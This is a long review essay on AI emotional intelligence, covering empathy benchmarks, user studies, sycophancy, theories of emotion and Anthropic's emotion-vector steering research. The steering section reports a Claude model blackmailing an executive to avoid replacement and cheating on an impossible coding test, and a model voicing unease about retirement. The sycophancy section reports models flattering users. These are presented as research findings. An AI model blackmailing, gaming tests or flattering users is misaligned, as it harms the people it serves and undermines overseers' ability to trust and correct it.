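| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 53.4% | 994 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 47.1% | 975 | 1089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9% | 44.0% | 1054 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 1252 | 1080 |
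| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 46.9% | 1214 | 1263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 39.8% | 996 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 43.7% | 997 | 1150 |

All nine models identified hidden emotions less accurately than open ones in both Chinese and English. In one item, Mary has discovered that her husband deletes his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He tells her he was only clearing his phone's memory. She says she understands and asks whether she should leave the two of them to it. Her words are accommodating, but the right answer is dissatisfaction or anger. GPT-5 scored 66.9% on open emotions in Chinese and 57.6% on hidden ones. In English, its score fell from 60.3% to 31.9%, and no model scored above 38.3% on hidden emotions. A typical mistake was mistaking quiet resistance for hurt. When a senior colleague dismissed a proposal as immature and its author asked whether he had any specific suggestions, most models labelled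 the author's emotion "grievance".

These low scores partly reflect strict marking. A model had to match the experts' choice exactly from a list of 62 emotions, which includes dissatisfaction, annoyance, irritability, frustration and resentment separately. The list was also tailored to emotions that Chinese speakers express, and every model scored higher overall in Chinese, including the American ones. This suggests some items lost meaning in translation, although Lv and colleagues translated them back to check. But the open and hidden items use the same list and marking, so strict marking alone cannot explain the gap between their scores.

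The models differed most in grading suicide risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 77.2% of these items correctly in Chinese, while GLM-4.5 graded 33.9% correctly. Most models tended to overestimate the risk. Several rated it as raised for someone who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday.

GPT-5 came second on the keyed items in both languages, but last in Chinese conversation and eighth in English conversation. Kimi K2 came seventh on the Chinese keyed items and second in Chinese conversation. The nine models' rankings on the two halves of the benchmark correlate at about −0.3 in each language, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models.

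One scenario shows what the judge disliked. A woman has cooked an anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home at ten without a present, though a week earlier he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply pointed out that contrast and explained why it hurt. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave a structured set of options for talking to him. In English, GPT-5 had the second-highest rating for helping people cope, at 1474, but only 604 for sounding natural, so its manner seems to have been more of a problem than its advice.

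The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also a contestant. It saw the replies without names and in both orders, and it ranked itself third in Chinese and seventh in English, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Lv and colleagues had first compared possible judges with three psychologists on 75 questions. Gemini's agreement with the psychologists was 0.64 overall and 0.57 on naturalness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's was slightly higher overall (0.67) but lower on naturalness (0.43). The instructions told the judge to mark down replies of more than 300 English words and to penalise stock phrases. These rules make sense when the user is upset, but they mean that GPT-5's low rating partly measures how far its style departs from them, and a user who wanted a plan might have preferred its replies.

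### What the ratings mean

Lv and colleagues present the conversation scores as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In Chinese, Doubao's rating was 1251.7 and GPT-5's was 824.9, a difference of 426.8. Under the rating formula, Doubao should win about 11.7 times (10^(426.8/400)) for each time it loses, or about 92% of the time. But GPT-5 won 34.73% of their comparisons that had a winner, so Doubao won only about 65%, which corresponds to a difference of about 110 points.

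| GPT-5's opponent | Language | GPT-5's expected wins | GPT-5's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | Chinese | 8% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | Chinese | 10% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chinese | 21% | 34% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | English | 32% | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | English | 14% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | English | 22% | 25% |

The ratings overstate some differences and understate others, probably because they are not ordinary Elo ratings. Lv and colleagues used a related system called TrueSkill and gave more weight to overwhelming victories than to narrow ones. A model can therefore build a large lead from a moderate number of overwhelming wins, or a small lead from many narrow ones. Each rating also depends on results against all the other models. The order of the models is safer to rely on than the distances between them. GPT-5 lost most of its decided comparisons with all three opponents in both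 languages, which supports its low position.

### Asking the person in the conversation

Developers have since replaced all nine models in FACET. AttuneBench, also from May 2026, includes later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and uses the judgments of the people who took part in the conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with unnamed chatbots on assigned topics such as money, politics and friends, and marked changes in their mood. For each reply, they also saw an alternative based on what they had said they wanted and wrote the version they would have preferred. They then compared all three. Lubrano and colleagues later showed the conversations to eleven models one turn at a time and asked them to predict the person's moods and preferences.

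Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a person preferred, but it was right only 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a slight tendency to rank the three replies in reverse order. The skills were again largely independent. On yes-or-no questions about how the person wanted the chatbot to behave, Mistral Large came first and Opus 4.7 last. Opus 4.7 also almost never identified what had felt wrong to people in the conversations they rated poorly. Opus 4.7 is a strong model, so its near-zero score may partly reflect the form of its answers.

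Eleven people are a small sample, and one of the three replies was always the participant's own, which many would prefer. A model could therefore gain points by spotting human writing. Predicting which reply someone prefers is also a different skill from writing one. Still, AttuneBench, like FACET, found that models' success at recognising emotions is a poor guide to their other emotional skills. It tested newer models than FACET did, and its main results don't depend on a model judge.

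### Ratings of AI empathy

AI usually does well when people rate single replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, and rated both replies for compassion on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, GPT-4 scored 4.08, compared with 3.50 for the five best of ten human writers. In the third, it scored 4.08, compared with 3.47 for volunteers trained to answer a crisis line.

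The crisis responders' replies did no better than those of the selected lay writers. The responders' training may add little to a short written message, since they usually talk to callers by phone. The raters were also onlookers, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that the results may not apply to people who are themselves in distress.

Festor and colleagues distinguished cognitive empathy (knowing what another person feels), emotional empathy (feeling something in response) and motivational empathy (wishing to help). In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice for a friend whose relationship was in trouble. Advice from GPT-4 scored higher than human advice for quality (4.02 against 3.58), cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92). The two did not reliably differ on emotional empathy, which participants judged by whether the writer seemed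 to share the friend's feelings or situation. A second experiment with 500 people showed the same pattern.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports in its title that people can like formulaic replies. Favourable ratings of single replies therefore don't necessarily conflict with FACET, in which stock phrases counted against a model, because a formula is hard to notice in one reply and probably much easier to notice after twenty.

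### When people know that a machine wrote the reply

People value the same reply less when they believe a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the label named a person, they found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. Those who suspected that the supposed person had used AI also valued the reply less. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, the parts of empathy that people are least inclined to credit to a machine.

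But labelling a reply as AI-written does not always cancel the AI's advantage. In the comparison with crisis responders, GPT-4's lead in compassion was 0.83 points when participants did not know who had written each reply, and 0.38 points when they did. Festor and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the label in their first experiment, but almost a third of the participants could not remember what they had been told and were excluded. Among the rest, the AI label had the lowest average rating on every measure, so a small penalty seems more likely than none. In the second experiment, which used more prominent labels, the AI label lowered ratings of quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08.

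People may also avoid AI empathy even though they rate it highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between two accurately labeled decks of replies, one written by people and one by GPT-4o. Participants chose the human deck 57% to 62% of the time in the first three studies, yet rated the AI replies higher in all three. The gap in empathy ratings was 0.83 points on a seven-point scale in the second study, where undergraduate assistants had written the human replies, but only 0.18 in the third, which used replies from selected writers and crisis responders. These ratings may favor AI because participants rated AI replies only when they had chosen them, and probably chose them when they were most open to them. A review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, describes a similar pattern across the wider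 literature. People rate AI-written text higher, give lower ratings to text they believe is by AI, and still prefer human empathy.

### Effects on users

A reply can please someone without helping them. The best-known clinical evidence on whether chatbots help comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at the researchers' own university. The trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

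Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list controls for the passage of time, but it cannot separate the chatbot's skill from the effects of attention and hope. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people benefited from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. Some of the benefit may therefore come from talking about feelings. Therabot also had specialised training, and staff monitored its messages, so the trial is poor evidence about unsupervised general chatbots. Lubrano and colleagues cite research in which models responded unreliably to people with suicidal thoughts and sometimes made matters worse.

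Findings on loneliness depend on how long and how much people use a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and that feeling heard explained much of the effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was spoken or written, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

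### Pleasing people instead of helping them

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is easy to confuse with emotional intelligence because both can feel supportive. For example, telling someone that their anger at a friend is understandable may be good support, but telling them that they were right to read the friend's private messages may be sycophantic.

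*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for any method that scores empathy by asking people which reply they like.

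It also makes training difficult. Developers commonly show people two replies and record which one they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher with the reward model. If people choose the more flattering reply even slightly more often, the reward model learns to score flattery higher, and over thousands of small adjustments the language model becomes more flattering. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

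OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in a pre-release trial seemed to like the new version, though some of the company's expert testers felt it was slightly off.

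A model that behaves this way may still be able to do better. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots that had answered correctly often abandoned their answer when the user merely questioned it. Developers can also train models to do this less. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues gave models extra training on invented examples in which a user states an opinion about a claim, but the right answer does not depend on that opinion. The models then followed users' opinions less often on new questions.

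That method works most easily where a claim is plainly true or false. Developers have no answer key for whether a grieving person needs comfort or a challenge, so they need another measure of what helps, such as the judgment of experienced therapists or how the person is doing weeks later. Both cost far more to collect than a thumbs-up. Because users like and return to models that flatter them, a company that trains against sycophancy may become less popular.

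## Whether a general system needs emotions of its own

A chatbot can recognise grief and write a comforting reply without grieving. But some researchers think a capable system would need emotions of its own, because emotions do things that reasoning alone cannot. People often conflate three questions in this debate: whether a system has internal states that work like emotions, whether it feels anything, and whether it needs either to be general. A system might have a state that makes it stop and avoid danger, as fear does, without feeling afraid. It might also work well without such a state.

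### Emotion as an interrupt

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thinking is tied to emotion and serves many motives at once, whereas computer programs pursued a single goal. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, took up the objection in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was writing about people, but his argument applies to any system that can attend to only a few things at a time.

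Simon described a mind that works through a hierarchy of goals. To reach the 1400 block, a person walks a block, crosses an intersection, checks the number and repeats. If another need arises, such as thirst, it waits in a queue. The person drops a goal on achieving it, on doing well enough, on running out of time, or after trying every available method without success. None of this requires emotion, and it works as long as needs arise well before they must be met. It fails when a need is immediate, such as avoiding a car that comes round the corner while the person is crossing.

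To survive, the person also needs an interrupt system, which keeps watch during the main task and can stop it to start another. Simon listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety. He linked much of what people call emotional behaviour to this system. Interruption usually helps, as when a trained soldier hears aircraft and carries out an elaborate drill. But an intense and persistent trigger does harm, because it keeps interrupting the response it set off.

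The theory also explains why emotion fades with practice. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps interrupting a conversation to watch the road, while a skilled rider can do both. Other people are the least predictable part of most environments, which is why dealing with them is so emotional.

Simon's argument doesn't depend on feelings, which he assumed come from the body's arousal after an interruption. He argued that an agent with several needs, limited attention and a fast-changing environment must be able to drop what it is doing. That is hard to dispute, but even simple machines can meet this requirement. A laptop that saves its files and shuts down when the battery runs low has a simple interrupt system, and few people would say it has emotions.

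### Patients who reasoned well and decided badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied patients in whom emotion seemed to play a less obvious role in decisions. One patient, E.V.R., had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. He scored perfectly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which involves working out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", so this part of his abstract reasoning was intact. He also solved social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as other people when someone described them to him. Yet in his own life he repeatedly made decisions against his interests and did not learn from the results.

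Bechara, Damasio and colleagues devised the Iowa gambling task to reproduce this problem in the laboratory (*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, 1994). The player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks, without knowing that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
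|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A card from A or B therefore loses $25 on average, and a card from C or D earns $25. Players cannot calculate this exactly as they go, so they have to develop a sense of which decks are risky. Even people with superior memory and IQ could not give the figures when the researchers asked them to keep track aloud.

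The 44 healthy participants at first preferred the high-paying decks, A and B, then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group. E.V.R. did no better when he repeated the task over the following months.

The patients did avoid a deck for a while after a large loss, so penalties affected them. In an unpublished version of the task with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the immediate outcome again had more influence. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad. One possible reason was that they could not hold future outcomes in mind long enough. According to Damasio's own explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, signals from the body, or the brain's record of them, mark an option as good or bad when a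 healthy person considers it. In the follow-up study *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. Patients with prefrontal damage lacked the response people normally show when anticipating an outcome.

Critics have challenged most parts of this evidence. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes one objection, that Damasio's team asked questions too vague to reveal what players knew. Maia and McClelland used a more detailed questionnaire and argued that players can consciously learn early in the game which decks are good. If so, players don't need a hunch to choose the good decks.

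The decks are another problem. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* points out that they differ in how often penalties occur as well as in their long-run result. Someone who simply disliked frequent penalties would choose B and D, one of which is bad and the other good. In the payoffs set out in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, each penalty in deck C is $50, which exactly cancels the payment. No card from that deck ever leaves the player worse off, so liking it takes no foresight.

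Poor scores don't point to one kind of damage either. According to *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task*, later studies found poor scores in patients with damage to several other regions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Some of the brain-damaged people who played normally in 1994 had injuries in that same area.

The role of the body is also in doubt. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions "rather overwhelming". According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Damasio's defenders argue that none of the objections to the task is fatal and that other kinds of data support the somatic marker hypothesis. The article adds that critics seem to assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning.

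The patients had real trouble in daily life, whatever the card game measures. They show that someone can do well on reasoning tests and still make terrible decisions, which is a good reason to distrust such tests as a measure of general ability. But the patients are evidence about human brains, and if a somatic marker serves to attach a value to an option, a machine might do the same with a number.

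### Emotion as a value function

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Asked what the equivalent of emotion is in machine learning, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

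A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers that score the results. For a situation $s$ and a policy $\pi$ (the agent's way of choosing actions), the value is the expected total of future rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\right]$$

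Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose that an agent has to repair a program. It receives a reward of 1 if the repair works and nothing otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 1. If it succeeds from its present situation 60% of the time, the value is 0.6. It decides to rewrite one part of the program and finds that this breaks several others. From here it succeeds only 20% of the time, so the value is 0.2. The rewrite itself earned no reward, and the change in prospects is:

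$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 0 + 0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$$

The negative number marks the rewrite as a mistake before anyone has graded the repair, and training can discourage the same choice in future. A programmer's sinking feeling might work similarly. Sutskever gave the example of chess, where a player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong long before the game ends.

Reinforcement learning has used value functions for decades. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. Value functions have been less prominent in the training of reasoning models. In the simple method Sutskever described, the model works through thousands of steps to reach a solution, and the solution's score then counts for every step. DeepSeek trained R1 by comparing the score of each attempt with the average for several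 attempts at the same problem. This average is a rough estimate of the expected score before the model begins, but it cannot identify which step went wrong.

Patel mentioned one reason for the omission, from DeepSeek's R1 paper: a half-finished line of reasoning is hard to judge because a model may pursue a wrong idea, then go back and recover. Sutskever thought deep learning could overcome this difficulty and expected developers to use value functions in future, if they did not already.

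In the same interview he said that anything a value function can do is possible without one, "just more slowly". On this account, a missing value function would slow a system's learning without limiting what it could learn. He said the more fundamental weakness of models is that they generalise much worse than people. He also thought that training on text might supply whatever the brain-damaged man had lost, though he wasn't sure.

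A value function also leaves out much of what emotions do. It reduces a situation to one number, but fear and anger, though both unpleasant, lead to different actions. If a model has states that work like emotions, they should change its behavior in different ways, not just raise or lower its estimate of how well things are going.

### Emotion representations in a Claude model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", they first had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and thought.

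The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the space of activations. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the two main dimensions along which the vectors varied correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and arousal (0.66).

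Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed that this part of the evidence is weaker than it might seem. He used static word vectors, which record which words each word tends to appear near but ignore word order and context. A simple classifier given the average of a story's word vectors picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used others that a different model had written to the same instructions. Stories about grief evidently share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple method to find a similar arrangement of emotions.

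Two other kinds of evidence are harder to explain by vocabulary, and Barenholtz accepts that his method cannot address them. One uses almost identical messages in which a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose changed from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user sounded cheerful.

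The other kind of evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations or subtract one from them as it runs. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

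Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one test, an AI email assistant learns that its company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution can. It can cheat because the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a formula gives the right total without adding every number. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations.

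| Change to the model | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding the "angry" vector at high strength made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which lost it its leverage. A single estimate of value could not produce all of these effects.

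Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unmodified model politely explained how coincidences mislead people, but with "loving" added it called the paintings a "profound gift".

A reader of the model's output could easily miss such states. The model cheated in composed, methodical prose when "desperate" was added, although when "calm" was subtracted, its output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

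Steering experiments show what happens when researchers artificially strengthen a pattern, but not how much the pattern matters in ordinary use. Some evidence on ordinary use comes from runs without steering, in which versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail also tended to produce more activity along the "desperate" vector. All of these results come from one model.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of an emotional person and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not conclude from this that Claude feels anything. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The model learned about emotions by predicting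 human writing, and it uses that knowledge when it plays the part of an assistant.

The vectors differ from human emotions in how long they last and whom they concern. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. The researchers trained a separate detector for a lasting emotional state, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion. The model can look back at earlier text, so it may reconstruct an emotion when one is relevant instead of maintaining it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the findings as evidence of emotion concepts and "not complete artificial emotions".

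### Giving an agent an emotional memory

Developers can add persistence from outside the model. Croissant, Frister and colleagues (2024) did this for video game characters in *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents*. Their design draws on appraisal theory.

The character's memory starts with a description of its personality and circumstances. When the player types a message, the program stores it and prompts the language model to describe what the character now feels. It stores that description too, then prompts the model for a reply based on the whole memory. If the player announces a move abroad, for example, the program might record that the character feels hurt because the player had promised to stay. That record can still affect the character's replies ten messages later, when the conversation is about something else.

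Croissant and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones, first by analysing the text each produced and then in a randomised study with players. Their design did better on a range of measures. They aimed to make a believable character, though, and nobody tested whether the stored emotions helped it make better decisions. The design does show that a few lines of text in a file can serve as a lasting state with some of the effects of an emotion.

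### Asking a model what it feels

Psychologists usually learn about people's feelings by asking them, and some researchers have tried this with models. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) compared cognitive empathy with affective, or emotional, empathy in 11 language models, the strongest of which dated from 2024.

The best models did well on cognitive empathy. GPT-4o scored 80% on the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. Three models had perfect scores on stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion, but the best human group in that comparison was a group of eight-year-olds. Results varied more on photographs of eyes, where GPT-4o averaged about 83%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% and Italian master's students 67%.

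The models completed the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, a measure of affective empathy on which people report how often they have certain feelings. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 45. Six of the smaller or weaker models scored 0 or 1. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have high cognitive and low affective empathy, and suggest that this combination could let models give support without emotional fatigue.

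The low scores are hard to interpret even as self-reports. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe a lack of empathy and are scored in reverse, so a model that answered "never" to everything would score 32 out of 64. To score zero, a model would have to claim complete callousness or, more plausibly, decline to answer because it is an AI, with each refusal earning no points.

A model's statements about its feelings also depend on how its developer trained it. Sofroniew and colleagues asked two versions of Sonnet 4.5 how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic would retire them. The version that had not yet been trained as an assistant replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The finished version wrote that, if it had something like continuous experience, there would be "something unsettling about obsolescence". A questionnaire would score the two versions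 differently, but we could not tell from the scores whether either one felt anything.

### What a general system would need

If general AI means matching people across cognitive tasks, it needs feelings only if they improve performance in a way that no unfelt state could. Nothing in Simon's interrupt system or in the formula for a value function refers to feeling, and none of these experiments tested for it.

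The case for states that work like emotions is stronger. An agent that runs for hours in a changing environment has to detect urgent events and check whether its plan is working. Developers can supply these functions with ordinary software, such as a program that watches for new messages or a second model that scores progress. Some may also arise from training on human text. During one long coding session, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active as the model registered how much of its text allowance it had used, and it wrote that it needed to be efficient. This resembles Simon's second kind of trigger, a warning that the body is running out of something. But the same vector also led the model to cheat on an impossible task when it should have reported that the task was impossible.

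A more direct test would be to suppress a model's emotion representations and see whether its judgement deteriorates as E.V.R.'s did. Sofroniew and colleagues did part of this by subtracting one emotion at a time. Subtracting "desperate" stopped the model from blackmailing people, but reducing "nervous" made it blackmail them more often and with fewer moral reservations. These experiments measured misconduct, though, and a model could behave badly and still plan a project or choose between two investments just as well.

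## Finding a rule from a few examples

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which E.V.R. scored perfectly, requires the player to find an unstated rule. Most tests of abstract reasoning also require this, and they use unfamiliar material so that people cannot answer from memory. This works less well for machines, because developers can train a system on a million similar puzzles beforehand.

### Raven's matrices and a machine version

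The psychologist John Raven introduced his Progressive Matrices test in 1936. A typical item is a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing and eight figures to choose from. If the first row holds one, two and three circles, the second holds two, three and four squares, and the third begins with three and four triangles, the missing cell should hold five triangles. The instructions do not define a correct answer, and an ingenious person could find a reason to pick any of the eight figures. In practice, the correct figure is the one with the simplest justification.

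Scores are a good guide to verbal and mathematical as well as spatial reasoning. But, as with other tests, coaching can make them misleading. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that this risk is greater with neural networks, which can memorise far more than people can.

These researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote a program that generates matrix puzzles. It builds each puzzle from one to four combinations of a relation, an object and a property. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shapes get steadily darker along a row or column. The training set had 1.2 million puzzles. The best network, which compared the panels in pairs, chose the right answer for 62.6% of new puzzles of the same kinds. A standard image-recognition network scored 42.0%, and guessing would score 12.5%.

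The researchers then withheld something from training and tested the best network on it.

| What the network had not met in training | Score on familiar kinds of puzzle | Score on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shades and sizes between those it had seen | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Certain pairings of familiar combinations | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Shades and sizes beyond the range it had seen | 69.3% | 17.2% |
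| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The last row gives the most informative result: the network had learned rules about the colour of lines, but it did no better than guessing when the same rules applied to shapes. A person who can follow such a rule for lines can almost certainly follow it for shapes. The network's good score on familiar puzzles was therefore poor evidence that it had learned "gets steadily darker" as an idea it could apply elsewhere.

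A network can score well even without the matrix. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) describes a flaw in RAVEN, another large set of generated puzzles, whose makers created each wrong answer by changing one property of the right one. If the choices are a large black triangle, a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square, most are large, most are black and most are triangles, so the answer is the large black triangle. Networks given only the choices scored over 90%, while people who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84%. Other researchers later produced versions without this flaw.

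### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turns this problem into a definition. Given unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task, so skill alone is no measure of intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. In simplified form:

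$$\text{Intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \left[ \text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Skill is how well the system does on new cases of the task after training. Value is a weight that the formula's user can set to make some tasks count more than others. Priors are the useful knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the useful new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its priors and the simplest program that handles the training examples.

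Chollet measures the last three terms by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of something, written $H$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. $H(A \mid B)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $A$ when it already has $B$. Generalisation difficulty is then:

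$$GD = \frac{H(\text{solution} \mid \text{training solution, initial system})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A system's starting knowledge supplies 200 bits, so its priors are 0.2. Training supplies another 300, so its experience is 0.3. Generalisation difficulty might be 0.6, a little more than the half that remains, because the simplest program that handles the training examples leaves out details that matter later. If the system ends with a skill of 1, the fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. A slower learner that needs to see the same information several times might reach the same skill with an experience of 0.8. Its fraction would be 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6, so it counts as half as intelligent on this task.

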